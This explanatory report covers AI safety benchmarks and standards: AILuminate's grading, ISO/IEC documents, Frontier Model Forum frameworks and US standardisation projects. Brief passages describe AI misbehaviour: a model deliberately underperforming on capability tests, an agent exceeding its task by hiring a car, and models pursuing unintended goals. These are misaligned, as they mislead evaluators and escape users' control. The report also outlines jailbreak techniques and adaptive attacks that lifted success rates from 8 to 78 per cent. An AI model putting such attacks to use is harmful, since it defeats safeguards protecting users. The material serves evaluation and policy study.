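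The true rates are probably lower, because MLCommons tuned the evaluators to miss as few violations as possible and accepted many false alarms in return. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the false alarms do limited damage to the grades because they affect the reference models too, but they don't cancel out when one rate is divided by the other. Suppose the evaluators catch every real violation and also flag 10 per cent of acceptable answers, and the reference's true violation rate is 4 per cent. Its measured rate is then 13.6 per cent. A system with a true rate of 1 per cent would have a measured rate of 10.9 per cent, a ratio of 0.8, and would get Good instead of Very Good. A system with a true rate of 16 per cent would have a measured rate of 24.4 per cent and get Fair instead of Poor. False alarms pull grades towards the middle, and with this many of them even a system with no violations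 couldn't get Excellent.

These error rates are invented, so the real effect may be smaller. Still, Ghosh and colleagues consider evaluator error the largest source of uncertainty they have observed, and acknowledge that a system's margin of error can span more than one grade. Buyers should be wary of choosing a supplier because its system scored one grade higher.

### Results since 2024

MLCommons published its first results, which graded 15 systems, as *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*. None got Excellent. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got Very Good, as did Google's small Gemma 2 9b and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE. Eight systems got Good, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Two Mistral models got Fair on their own and Good with a filter on their output, so the better grade doesn't apply if a buyer leaves out the filter. OLMo, an older model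 from a non-profit, got Poor; MLCommons had included it as a control to show that the test was hard enough to fail.

Those results are now mainly of historical interest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives later English grades, mostly for the same models. Phi 4 joined the Very Good group, and Mistral Large with its filter moved up to it. The same chapter discusses developers' disclosures about GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so the newest named grades it could report were for models well behind those on sale.

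French was the second language of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*. In the French edition, Mistral Large with its filter was graded Very Good, while Gemma 2 9b and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 Mini were graded Good. The page also lists three systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, that qualified for inclusion but have no grade because their providers either prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit the results. NVIDIA's place on this list is awkward because the AILuminate paper's first author works there.

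AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) reported that MLCommons planned at launch to add French, Chinese and Hindi in 2025. French results are available, but MLCommons lists Hindi as still in development and Chinese as both covered and in development. The English chat test is still version 1.0, two years after its release. MLCommons went from a trial version to a finished one within a year, far faster than an ISO committee could, but it has been slower to revise the finished version.

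MLCommons has put much of its later effort into new tests. One measures resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, for example through role-play or by putting a request into code. MLCommons first runs ordinary harmful prompts, then applies a fixed set of attacks and compares the two grades. Its *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* calls the difference the "Resilience Gap". The same evaluator judges both runs, so a change in the judging can't explain the difference.

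The first release, version 0.5, covered 39 text systems and five that also accept images. According to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, 35 of the 39 text systems got a lower grade under attack. Twenty-nine fell by one grade and six by two, five of them from Good to Poor. No system got better than Good under attack. These are the most informative results in the AILuminate family, but buyers can't use them to choose a product because MLCommons doesn't name the systems while a benchmark is in development.

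A fixed set of attacks also understates what a determined person could do. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the French company PRISM Eval wrote software that adapts its prompts to the model it is attacking. The prompts' success rate rose from 8 to 78 per cent in fewer than five rounds. Using the same attacks on every model makes the comparison fair, but it will miss some of each model's weak points, because techniques that worked on one model often did poorly on another.

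MLCommons is also developing a benchmark for agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a flight instead of only answering questions. It released version 0.1 in February to get feedback (MLCommons, 2026). The benchmark sorts agents into levels. At the research level, an agent may be able to do the task. At the next level, "Capable", it can do the task in usual circumstances, and at "Bounded" it also stays within the task it was given. An airline-booking agent that found the right flight and then hired a car without being asked would reach "Capable" but not "Bounded". MLCommons wants the levels to inform decisions about adopting agents. It also wants to use them to focus its own testing where the results would be most useful, since it can't cover every task.

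### Does ISO set the objectives?

According to MLCommons, ISO sets "broad direction, clear objectives, and qualitative requirements", and benchmark organisations turn these into measurements that they can revise as AI changes. On this view, ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to manage its risks, and AILuminate shows whether it has succeeded.

A company could use AILuminate and ISO/IEC 42001 together. The standard requires testing without naming a test, so the company could run AILuminate before each release and show the results to its auditor. But the standard gave MLCommons no objective for harmful answers to measure, because it lets each company set its own risk criteria. MLCommons chose the 12 hazards, decided which answers are acceptable and drew the lines between grades. Ghosh and colleagues also aim to do much more than measure objectives set by others. The first aim they give for their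 assessment standard is to enable an international standard for a set of hazards, as common ground for minimum safety requirements.

MLCommons also set these objectives with less consultation than ISO requires. SC 42 would have sent a draft to national bodies for comment. The MLCommons working group is open to anyone and decides by consensus, but Ghosh and colleagues list the lack of a public comment period among the benchmark's limitations, along with its reliance on American English and American cultural norms.

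Meanwhile, ISO and IEC are starting to work on measurement. Five of their documents are relevant to AILuminate. The stages given for the first four are those MLCommons reported a month after an SC 42 meeting in Sydney.

| Document | What it covers | Stage | MLCommons' part |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42119-2 | Techniques for testing AI systems throughout their life | Publication | Cited as an example |
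| ISO/IEC 42119-3 | Verification and validation, including formal methods and simulation | Publication | Cited as an example |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Building benchmarks, and assessing generative AI that responds to prompts | In development | Contributor |
| ISO/IEC 42003 | How to put ISO/IEC 42001 into practice | In development | Contributor |
| ISO/IEC TR 42106:2026 | Benchmarking the quality of AI systems | Published in 2026 | None reported |

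Both documents cite MLCommons benchmarks as examples of standardised testing, which shows that the experts in SC 42 know MLCommons' work and consider it a reasonable model. A company could still follow either document without running an MLCommons benchmark. MLCommons doesn't specify whether the examples include AILuminate or only its older and better-known speed tests.

ISO/IEC 42119-8 could matter more, and it fits the division of labour least well. MLCommons says the document's central question is what makes a benchmark useful. It will also cover safety evaluation and red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults. NIST, the US standards agency, covers some of the same topics in a draft called NIST AI 800-2. MLCommons is helping to write the ISO/IEC document, and customers may one day use its criteria to judge MLCommons's own benchmark, AILuminate. MLCommons has more practical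 experience of the problem than most national delegations, so it would be odd to leave it out. But if the final text treats relative grades or a secret evaluator as good practice, readers should remember that MLCommons helped write it. Experts from other organisations and the national ballots provide some protection against the text favouring MLCommons's methods.

MLCommons wants ISO/IEC 42003, the guidance for ISO/IEC 42001, to show companies how to use benchmarks during development and after release as well as in a final check. If the guidance includes this, auditors may start asking for benchmark results, which would help AILuminate more than a citation in a testing document. A company could still get its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without those results, because guidance doesn't add requirements to the standard.

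ISO/IEC TR 42106:2026 is a Technical Report, so it can explain approaches to benchmarking but can't require, or even recommend, that a company run AILuminate or reach a certain grade.

MLCommons and SC 42 influence each other. MLCommons tries out a method, SC 42 turns some of the experience into general guidance, and people from MLCommons take part in both. According to MLCommons' descriptions, none of the documents it works on sets a maximum violation rate for a chatbot, and the only published scale for such rates is still its own.

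### The Global Assurance Program

In February 2026, MLCommons announced the AILuminate Global Assurance Program, with KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm among its backers. MLCommons said the program was meant to address the gap between ISO/IEC 42001's procedures and evidence about a particular model. The Linux Foundation gave much the same reason for Appia four months later. Google and Microsoft support both projects.

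The programme has three parts. The first is a benchmarking service that will let developers test a model privately before release, with practice runs while they are still adjusting it and an official run for a verified result. The second is a "risk label" that will summarise the results for managers and purchasing departments. The third is a framework for adapting the tests to other languages, regions and industries.

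The label is the part most likely to change what companies do, because a purchasing department can put it in a contract. Anyone could check a requirement such as "Suppliers must have a grade of at least Good", and it would make a voluntary score a condition of sale. But the requirement would be crude, because a bank and a children's charity would ask for the same overall grade although they worry about different hazards, and the threshold would move whenever the reference models changed. MLCommons also publishes a grade for each hazard, and a sensible contract would refer to those grades and to a particular version of the test.

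Appia and MLCommons could complement each other well. Appia plans criteria for who must prove what, but it has announced no limits on bad answers. MLCommons has a scale for bad answers, though it doesn't examine how a company is run. An Appia assessor could accept an official AILuminate result as evidence about a model, but neither organisation has announced such an arrangement.

### Training for the test, and other ways to mislead

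MLCommons forbids developers from training a model to refuse anything that resembles the 12,000 practice prompts, which would improve the grade without making the model much safer. Its rules also bar a company from advertising a grade for a system whose weights, instructions or filters differ from those tested, and from using results from an outdated version for safety decisions. MLCommons relies on technical checks and periodic declarations from developers, and it can publicly correct a false claim or permanently ban a system.

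It is hard to know how well this works, because a developer might improve its score through ordinary safety training on similar topics, and nobody could say exactly where honest improvement ends. The hidden prompts are the better safeguard, but when MLCommons tests a model that runs on the developer's servers, it has to send the prompts there, which risks exposing them. Ghosh and colleagues list this risk in an appendix on ways the benchmark could fail and the remedies they did or didn't adopt. They also record that they didn't put "canaries" (distinctive strings that would later reveal whether a model had trained on them) in the practice prompts.

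One entry in the same appendix concerns prompts that don't reflect what people really ask. It lists three possible remedies, including taking prompts from systems in use, but MLCommons had adopted none of them. Privacy is part of the reason, since few people would agree to have their questions about suicide or crime used this way.

The chat test also limits every conversation to one prompt and one answer. People rarely use chatbots that way, and someone with bad intentions can ask for a harmful plan one harmless piece at a time. Cisco, which sells AI security products, found in *Proprietary Problems* that single-prompt scores were a poor guide to how models behaved in longer conversations. MLCommons acknowledges the gap and has left longer conversations to future versions.

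Another concern is that some companies helped fund or develop a benchmark that grades their own systems. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* shows that Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA have all had people in the working group, and companies that sponsored the first release could choose to have their systems included. One of the three chairs on the AILuminate paper works for Google. As safeguards, MLCommons cites its board, which balances universities with small and large companies, and its own contractors, who made most of the business decisions. The first results give no sign of crude favouritism, since Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro got a lower grade than both of Anthropic's models.

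A subtler bias could come from choosing what to test and how to grade it. Companies that sell chatbots all benefit from a scale on which matching the best small open models counts as "Good". They also benefit from being free to opt out, because a buyer can't tell whether a missing company expected a bad grade or bans all outside testing in its terms of use.

AILuminate covers almost none of the most serious dangers. Its weapons category tests whether a chatbot gives an unacceptable answer to an amateur, not whether the model could guide a trained biologist through a difficult step, break into a computer network or evade its operators' control. Ghosh and colleagues point out that an expert attacker would get substantially more unsafe answers, and they didn't design their categories to assess the risk of actual harm. A weak model can also look safe because it is incompetent. In an MLCommons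 pilot with images, some open models avoided giving dangerous answers only because they had misunderstood the question. Frontier developers and government institutes use other tests for the most dangerous capabilities.

MLCommons answers most of these objections by saying that it has stated the limits openly. On its French results page, it warns that the tests have only "negative predictive power", meaning that a bad result reveals a problem but a good one doesn't establish that a model is safe. This is the right way to read the grades, but it is in tension with the decision to condense 12,000 answers into one word so that non-specialists can answer questions such as "Should I buy this system?"

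### Who acts on the grades

MLCommons says it has benchmarked 109 models, but that count doesn't show whether the results changed anyone's decisions. Its February announcement invites companies to use the grades when choosing suppliers but names none that already do. Some providers have asked for their results to be left out, which is a small sign that the grades matter to developers, since these providers presumably think others might read them.

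Stanford HAI compared what the developers of seven leading models reported at release. Nearly all gave results on shared tests of ability, such as mathematics and coding, but most entries for nine safety and responsibility benchmarks were blank. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two. AILuminate was not one of the nine, so the comparison can't show whether any developer reported it, but its absence suggests that reporting it hasn't become customary when a model is released. Developers do run their own safety tests, as Stanford HAI notes, but they rarely publish results that can be compared with a competitor's.

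ISO/IEC 42001 has done better by this measure. In a survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, 36 per cent of respondents named it as an influence on how their organisations use AI responsibly. The survey relies on managers' self-reports, and being influenced by a standard requires much less than being certified to it. But a company can show customers a certificate, while an AILuminate grade covers one version of one system and may be out of date within months.

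MLCommons compares its work with the New Car Assessment Program, which crash-tests cars and awards them stars. It reports that, in one large market, five-star cars rose from a negligible share of sales to more than 86 per cent over several decades. This is encouraging evidence of what a simple grade can achieve, but American carmakers can't ask the government to leave out a bad result, and the law requires them to show the stars on a new car's window sticker. Chatbot developers have no duty to display a grade, and most of the models they now sell have no named AILuminate grade.

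## The Frontier Model Forum's reports and the American frontier AI standard project

Frontier developers have mostly written their own rules for the most serious dangers, which AILuminate barely covers. They publish these rules in frontier safety frameworks that state which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities.

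Half of the twelve belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which has published five technical reports on putting the frameworks into practice. These reports are technical reports in the general sense, not the ISO/IEC sense. In June 2026, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) announced a project to write a formal standard on the same subject.

### An association of six developers

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Those six were still the only members when Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified to a US congressional committee on 4 June (Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*).

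The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* sets out three mandates: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance safety research, and to help companies, governments and researchers share information. To join, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work, and intends to contribute. These requirements exclude almost everyone who only buys, studies or insures AI. The board has one director from each member, and at least four of the six directors work in policy or public affairs.

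The Forum is small, with operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. It is registered under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, the category for business associations, though Meserole told Congress that it has a policy against lobbying. It also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million fund financed by the four founding companies and several philanthropic donors. A grant from the fund helped pay for the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of 322 questions on practical problems in virus research.

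The Forum's main advantage is its access to information from AI developers. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to tell each other about weaknesses in their models, threats against them and worrying new capabilities. Its reports draw on discussions among people who test models before release.

The Frontier Model Forum also works quickly. Its *Publications* page dates its first four technical reports between 22 April and 4 August 2025, a span of 15 weeks. An ISO/IEC committee normally takes 12 weeks to vote on whether to start work on a standard.

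### Tests, safeguards and outside assessors

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the first report in the series, describes three ways to find out whether a model has a dangerous capability. The method that takes the least work is to compare the model with an older one. If the new model consistently scores lower on biology benchmarks than one the company has already judged safe to release, the company can reasonably end the assessment there.

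If it doesn't, the company can look for a bottleneck, an ability that experts think a would-be attacker would lack and would need to cause serious harm. For example, novices may find instructions for growing a pathogen but lack the laboratory skills to follow them, so testers would check whether the model can make up for the missing skills. If no bottleneck remains, the company can simulate the threat. One group of novices attempts a harmless version of the whole task with the model's help, another attempts it without, and the difference in success rates measures how much the model contributes.

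Each of these assessments can give misleading results. A model may score low because it refused to answer or deliberately underperformed, or high because it had seen the questions in training. Comparing a model with its predecessors also requires benchmarks that can measure the difference between them. Meserole warned in his testimony that many public cyber benchmarks can no longer do this, because so many models now score close to the maximum.

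The Frontier Model Forum's report on safeguards, *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), covers five approaches. A developer can keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, train the model to refuse harmful requests, detect and block misuse, restrict who may use the model, or help governments and other outsiders defend themselves. The report also describes weaknesses in these methods. Filtering weapons research out of the training data may fail because a model can piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless chemistry. Researchers can make a model "unlearn" a subject after training, but someone with a small dataset may be able to teach it again. Developers therefore combine several safeguards, test them separately and together, and judge whether the residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, is acceptable.

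The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how outsiders can confirm a developer's results by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning, run different tests, or contribute expertise that the developer lacks. Repeating a test requires a nearly identical version of the model and a full record of the prompts and scoring rules, and the Forum concedes that this is often hard to arrange.

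The report leaves developers with most of the control. They bring in assessors "where appropriate", choose the timing and depth of the work, and provide only the minimum information necessary. Some secrecy is unavoidable when the subject is biological weapons, but an assessor who sees only what the developer considers necessary can't easily tell what is missing.

The Forum presents the practices in this report as emerging, not as "prescribed standards, especially as they do not exist at this time". It acknowledges that other industries already have standards for testing and accreditation, and promised a follow-up matching its terms to theirs. The follow-up was not on the Forum's list of publications a year later, at the end of July 2026.

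### How the Forum's members set thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) is the report most directly relevant to a future standard. It explains how the Forum's six members decide which risks a framework should cover and how much risk is too much.

A risk belongs in a framework if it has four features. The model must add to the danger beyond what a search engine would. The harm must be severe and widespread, meaning serious injury to many people or damage in the tens of billions of dollars. There must be a credible way for it to happen, even if it is unlikely. And it must happen too fast to stop or be impossible to reverse. The risk from a model that could teach a novice to make a nerve agent has all four features. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice can also hurt many people, but its developer can notice the complaints and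 correct the chatbot, so this risk would normally fall under the company's other policies.

Developers look for such risks through threat modelling, a method from cybersecurity and national security. Analysts can start from a disaster, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and work back to how an AI model might contribute. They can also start from a model's abilities and ask who might misuse them. Either way, they try to produce a detailed scenario that specifies the attacker, the tasks, the help the model would give and the other tools the attacker would need. Because there is little direct evidence, they consult experts, study past attacks and run tabletop exercises.

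The Forum's members have roughly agreed on three areas of concern: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and autonomous behaviour. The third area includes models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend and models that speed up AI research until nobody can keep up. Every member's framework covers at least two of these areas.

Frameworks usually have two thresholds. An "enabling capability threshold" describes an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the company released the model without extra safeguards. Meta's example is "PhD level proficiency in biology", in a scenario where that would help someone develop a biological weapon. A company can still release a model that crosses this threshold, but it has to add safeguards and examine the model more closely. An "acceptable deployment threshold" then determines whether the safeguards are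 good enough. OpenAI required them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk and Amazon required them to "appropriately mitigate" it, so the decision depends heavily on how those adverbs are interpreted.

The report's most difficult question is what to compare a new model with. A company can use a fixed baseline, such as the level of danger in 2023, or it can ask how much its model adds to what is already available. The Forum objects that the second method allows "risk creep". Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of success today and every company ignores an increase of less than a tenth of the current level. Ten new models that each raise the chance by 9 per cent of its previous level would bring it to almost 24 per cent, and no company would have exceeded its own threshold. With a fixed baseline, the second model would have exceeded it.

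When the report came out in June 2025, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon asked what a model added to existing tools. OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a similar model without comparable ones, provided it said so publicly and confirmed that the overall risk wouldn't rise meaningfully. Whether Google adopted some protections could depend on whether other companies adopted them too.

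Companies have a reason for these exceptions, since a careful developer loses customers to a careless one and the dangerous capability reaches the public anyway. The Frontier Model Forum, whose member companies a formal standard would cover, thinks a fixed baseline may be unsustainable "in the absence of industry-wide or international standards around risk". This is probably the best argument for a formal standard in the series.

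The report doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, a question the Forum says needs "inclusive public discourse" and input from many groups. The report is therefore fairly shallow, and two teams could follow it and end up with different thresholds, baselines and safeguards. It surveyed six companies, whose practices differed.

### Frameworks beside ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894

ISO 31000, which gives risk management guidance for any kind of organisation, was published long before the first frontier safety frameworks, and ISO/IEC 23894 adapts it to AI. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares these two standards, and some from other fields, with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. Most of the memo's 23 authors work at universities, research institutes or non-profits, and one is at the Standards Council of Canada.

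The table condenses their comparison. The word "evaluation" in it causes confusion because AI developers use it for a test of a model, which in ISO's terms is part of risk analysis. ISO uses "risk evaluation" for the later step, when the organisation decides whether the risk it has found is tolerable.

| Step | What the ISO standards ask for | What the frameworks usually have | What they tend to leave implicit |
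|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Terms for judging how much a risk matters | Capability thresholds | Why the threshold is where it is |
| Identification | A search for foreseeable risks, their sources and their effects | A list of risks chosen in advance | What "risk" means, and how new risks get onto the list |
| Analysis | An estimate of the level of risk | Mainly tests of the model | How test results translate into likelihood and severity |
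| Evaluation | A comparison of that level with the criteria | A check on whether the model has crossed a threshold | How the company deals with weak or conflicting evidence |
| Treatment | A plan to reduce the risk, and a judgement on what remains | Safeguards, sometimes specified in advance | How the company assesses the residual risk |

The frameworks include much that the standards don't. ISO 31000 contains no capability thresholds, so a developer can't use it to decide when a model's knowledge of virology becomes a concern. Anthropic and Microsoft begin with a quick check and carry out a fuller assessment only if the results are worrying, which saves effort when a company has many models and several dangers to consider. Ziosi and colleagues found that general risk standards rarely include such triggers or testing by outsiders, and neither ISO 31000 nor ISO/IEC 23894 deals explicitly with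 reporting serious incidents. The frameworks can also be more explicit about decisions. Meta's links its risk thresholds directly to stopping development, withholding the model or releasing it.

The frameworks' omissions are more basic. Most of them don't define risk, which ISO 31000 defines as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", while the standard for medical devices defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The frameworks also rarely justify their thresholds. Anthropic was one of the more explicit, explaining that it had loosely modelled its safety levels on the US government's rules for handling dangerous biological material.

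Aviation has an example of a justified threshold. Its regulators accept no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers can work back from that figure to how reliable each part must be. In an AI company's framework, by contrast, the "high" levels for biology and cyberattacks may represent quite different amounts of danger, and nobody outside the company can check.

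But the ISO standards have serious gaps of their own. They were written for AI systems with a particular use, and it is hard to describe the "intended use" of a model that writes poetry, software and legal advice. ISO reviews its standards about every five years, but few frontier models stay at the frontier for even a year. ISO 31000 also doesn't prescribe techniques for analysing risk. A companion standard, ISO 31010, describes some, but researchers have hardly explored whether they work for frontier AI. A developer could follow ISO/IEC 23894 carefully and still not know how to test whether its model would help a terrorist.

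### Taking Amazon's cyber threshold through the ISO steps

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) quotes the members' thresholds for cyberattacks, and Amazon's is among the more specific. A model crosses it if it gives a moderately skilled attacker "material uplift", beyond what public research and tools offer, in finding new, high-value software vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation. Such an attacker could be someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations.

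This is a good start on the identification step because Amazon has specified who the attacker is and what the model would help them do. An ISO-style description would also cover who gets hurt and how badly. A flaw in a hospital's patient records and a flaw in a bank's payment system might both be "high-value", but the first could lead to deaths and the second mostly to financial losses.

The analysis might include a trial like the simulations in the Forum's first report. In a hypothetical example, 40 computing students look for a new vulnerability in realistic software and try to exploit it. Two of the 20 who work without the model succeed, compared with eight of the 20 who use it. The model has raised the success rate from 10 to 40 per cent.

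That is a measure of capability, while ISO asks for a level of risk. To get from capability to risk, Amazon would have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how much damage they would do. The same trial result is consistent with very different levels of risk, depending on those estimates. If 100 people tried each year and a successful attack cost $5 million on average, the model would add 30 successful attacks and $150 million in damage a year. If only ten people tried, it would add $15 million. If 100 people tried and one in every 100 successful attacks shut down something vital and cost $10 billion, the expected extra damage would be more than $3 billion a year.

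At the evaluation step, Amazon asks whether the uplift is "material". Most people would call a jump from 10 to 40 per cent material, but a rise from 10 to 15 per cent is harder to judge. The comparison with public tools makes the judgement harder still. Meserole told Congress that frontier agents can already identify new vulnerabilities on their own. If the students in the comparison group could use the best models already on sale, perhaps 35 per cent would succeed, and the new model would add only five points. Amazon could then conclude that its model fell short of the threshold, even though attacks had become far easier than a few years earlier.

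Under ISO 31000, Amazon would compare the estimated risk with a criterion it had set beforehand, such as no more than $100 million in expected extra damage a year. As with ISO/IEC 42001, Amazon would choose the criterion itself but would have to write it down and explain it.

Risk treatment would begin with safeguards. Suppose that identity checks and a filter keep nine out of ten attackers from getting useful help. Of 100 attackers, 90 would still have the old 10 per cent chance of success and ten would have the new 40 per cent chance. That makes 13 successful attacks a year, three more than if the model didn't exist. At $5 million each, those three leave a residual risk of $15 million, well within the $100 million limit. If one successful attack in 100 costs $10 billion, the residual risk is more than $300 million and the company must do more. Amazon's test is whether the safeguards "appropriately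 mitigate" the risk, for example by stopping malicious users from reliably drawing out the capability. The filter might pass that test under either assumption about the cost of attacks.

The Forum has a reasonable defence of this approach. Its cyber report says that thresholds based on risk measure the right thing but are hard to apply reliably, because nobody can estimate future attacks with much confidence. The example supports this, since a company could defend either $15 million or $3 billion. A precise figure based on guesses might be worse than an adjective if people mistook it for a measurement. Still, an outsider can dispute an assumption of 100 attackers a year, but can say little about the word "material" except that they would have drawn the line elsewhere. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that a future standard require developers to explain their thresholds, including why they chose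 a quantitative or a qualitative one, and connect them to likelihood and severity.

### INCITS 594202x

The American project could be that standard. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), dated 16 June, invited people to work on "Information Technology—Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". The InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), which ANSI accredits to write American standards, is running it as project INCITS 594202x. The "202x" is presumably a placeholder for the publication year.

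The project covers the most advanced general-purpose models and their possible dangers to public safety and security, including biological and advanced cyber threats. ANSI wants a framework for the whole process of managing these risks. The Forum's reports cover similar topics, and the Forum is clearly interested in the project. Meserole said in ANSI's announcement that the standard would keep risk management in step with the technology, and he had mentioned "ongoing efforts to standardize frontier AI frameworks" to Congress 12 days earlier. But ANSI didn't name the project's proposer or say that the standard would build on the Forum's reports.

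ANSI's invitation went to industry, government, universities and civil society, and anyone interested could contact INCITS. No public list shows who accepted. The best clue is a session ANSI scheduled for its July conference in Denver, with Meserole as moderator and speakers from Microsoft, NIST and the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. Rohit Israni, who chairs the INCITS committee on AI and runs the company CertientAI, was due to speak beforehand.

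In June ANSI described the project as a new effort, and by early December there still seemed to be no public draft. If the work takes 18 to 36 months, as is common at ISO, the standard will appear between the end of 2027 and the middle of 2029. INCITS might be faster, since it doesn't have to consult dozens of countries. It is unclear whether the standard will contain requirements that auditors can check or, like ISO/IEC 23894, only guidance.

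### From an American standard to an international one

American standards developers often have international adoption in mind from the start. ASA Standards, which publishes acoustics standards, announces new projects on a form that includes a question about whether the result is meant to go to ISO or to JTC 1, the joint ISO/IEC committee. An INCITS standard on frontier AI would most naturally go to SC 42, where ANSI represents the United States.

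ANSI could try to make the American text an international standard in two ways. It could propose an ordinary SC 42 project with the text as the first draft, which experts from other countries could then rewrite. Or it could use the new Adoption Process, which would suit INCITS better if it wanted to keep its wording. But other countries might well reject rules for the world's most powerful models that were written without them, and the United States has only one vote.

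So far, AI risk standards have moved from international bodies to the United States. INCITS (2023) adopted ISO/IEC 23894 unchanged as an American standard, so the United States already has formal guidance on managing AI risks. The new project's title refers to "unique risks", which suggests that its proponents don't think this guidance is enough for frontier models.

### Should the companies supply the text?

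One objection to this work is that the companies are writing their own rules. The Forum's reports can influence policy even if INCITS uses none of their text. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) drew on them to advise the US government on testing. California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers, refers to industry practice as well as standards, so a company could be judged against practices it helped to describe.

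The reports seem to suit the Forum's members. In its cyber report, the Frontier Model Forum admits that words such as "significant" and "material" leave room for developers' own judgement and make it hard to compare companies. It calls for consensus on what "significant" means but doesn't propose a definition. It also notes that the frameworks concentrate on unskilled attackers and generally have no thresholds for highly skilled, well-funded groups, which may be able to do the most harm.

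Critics outside the companies have focused on whether the frameworks bind anyone. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They wanted to find out what each company had committed to, since new laws increasingly treat the frameworks as a way to hold developers accountable. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the federal government to set minimum standards for the frameworks. ARI (2026) argues that any regulation must ensure that developers' safety practices are adequate to the risks.

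The companies' defenders can reply that nobody else knows enough, because only the developers have tested these models throughout training, watched people try to get round the safeguards and seen which filters failed. A committee without them would probably produce the kind of abstract text that Ziosi and colleagues found in the ISO standards. INCITS, unlike the Forum, also admits participants from outside the AI companies. ANSI's rules for accredited standards developers call for openness, a balance of interests and a right of appeal, so a university or a consumer group can object to a weak clause and expect an answer.

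This reply is convincing about methods, because someone who has run a dozen trials with novices will write better instructions for the next one than someone who has only read about them. It is much less convincing about limits, because running trials gives a company no special authority to decide how many extra attacks a year the public should put up with. The Forum itself says that developers can't settle that question alone.

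An open invitation also doesn't guarantee a balanced committee. As at ISO, big companies can spare far more time for meetings than charities can, and outsiders who did attend would have less information. Ziosi and colleagues repeatedly had to allow that a company might be doing something internally that its framework didn't mention, and an academic on the INCITS committee would face the same difficulty. If Microsoft's representative said that a stricter threshold was unworkable, the academic would need to see Microsoft's test results to disagree. The committee could ask developers to support their proposals with anonymised results. Six of the twelve companies with frameworks, including xAI and NVIDIA, are outside the Forum and would have their own reasons to want to see those results.

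## NIST's draft guidance and the US government's AI testing centre

An academic on the INCITS committee would benefit from talking to people who have tested frontier models without working for the companies that build them. The US government employs some of these people at its AI testing centre, CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST also publishes guidance on how to test AI, which companies are free to ignore. Despite its name, NIST isn't a formal standards body like ISO.

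### A centre with three names

The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would stay within NIST (NIST, 2025). ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Lutnick telling an audience in late May that people wanted somewhere to find out whether a model was safe, and that "we're not going to regulate it".

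The centre's second name change came from an order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, which replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Within two weeks the centre was using its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The first change had already confused some people. In March, civil rights groups praised the centre under the incorrect name "Center for AI Safety and Innovation" in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026).

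The centre has a new name, but its mandate is worded nearly the same as in 2025. Under the current mandate, given in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, staff help write guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards. They also sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. They assess foreign models and represent American interests abroad, including by resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards.

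Giving both jobs to the same people makes sense, since experienced testers tend to write better instructions. The goal of dominance is less helpful, because other countries' delegates have reason to read an American draft more suspiciously if its authors' employer has announced that it wants to control the outcome.

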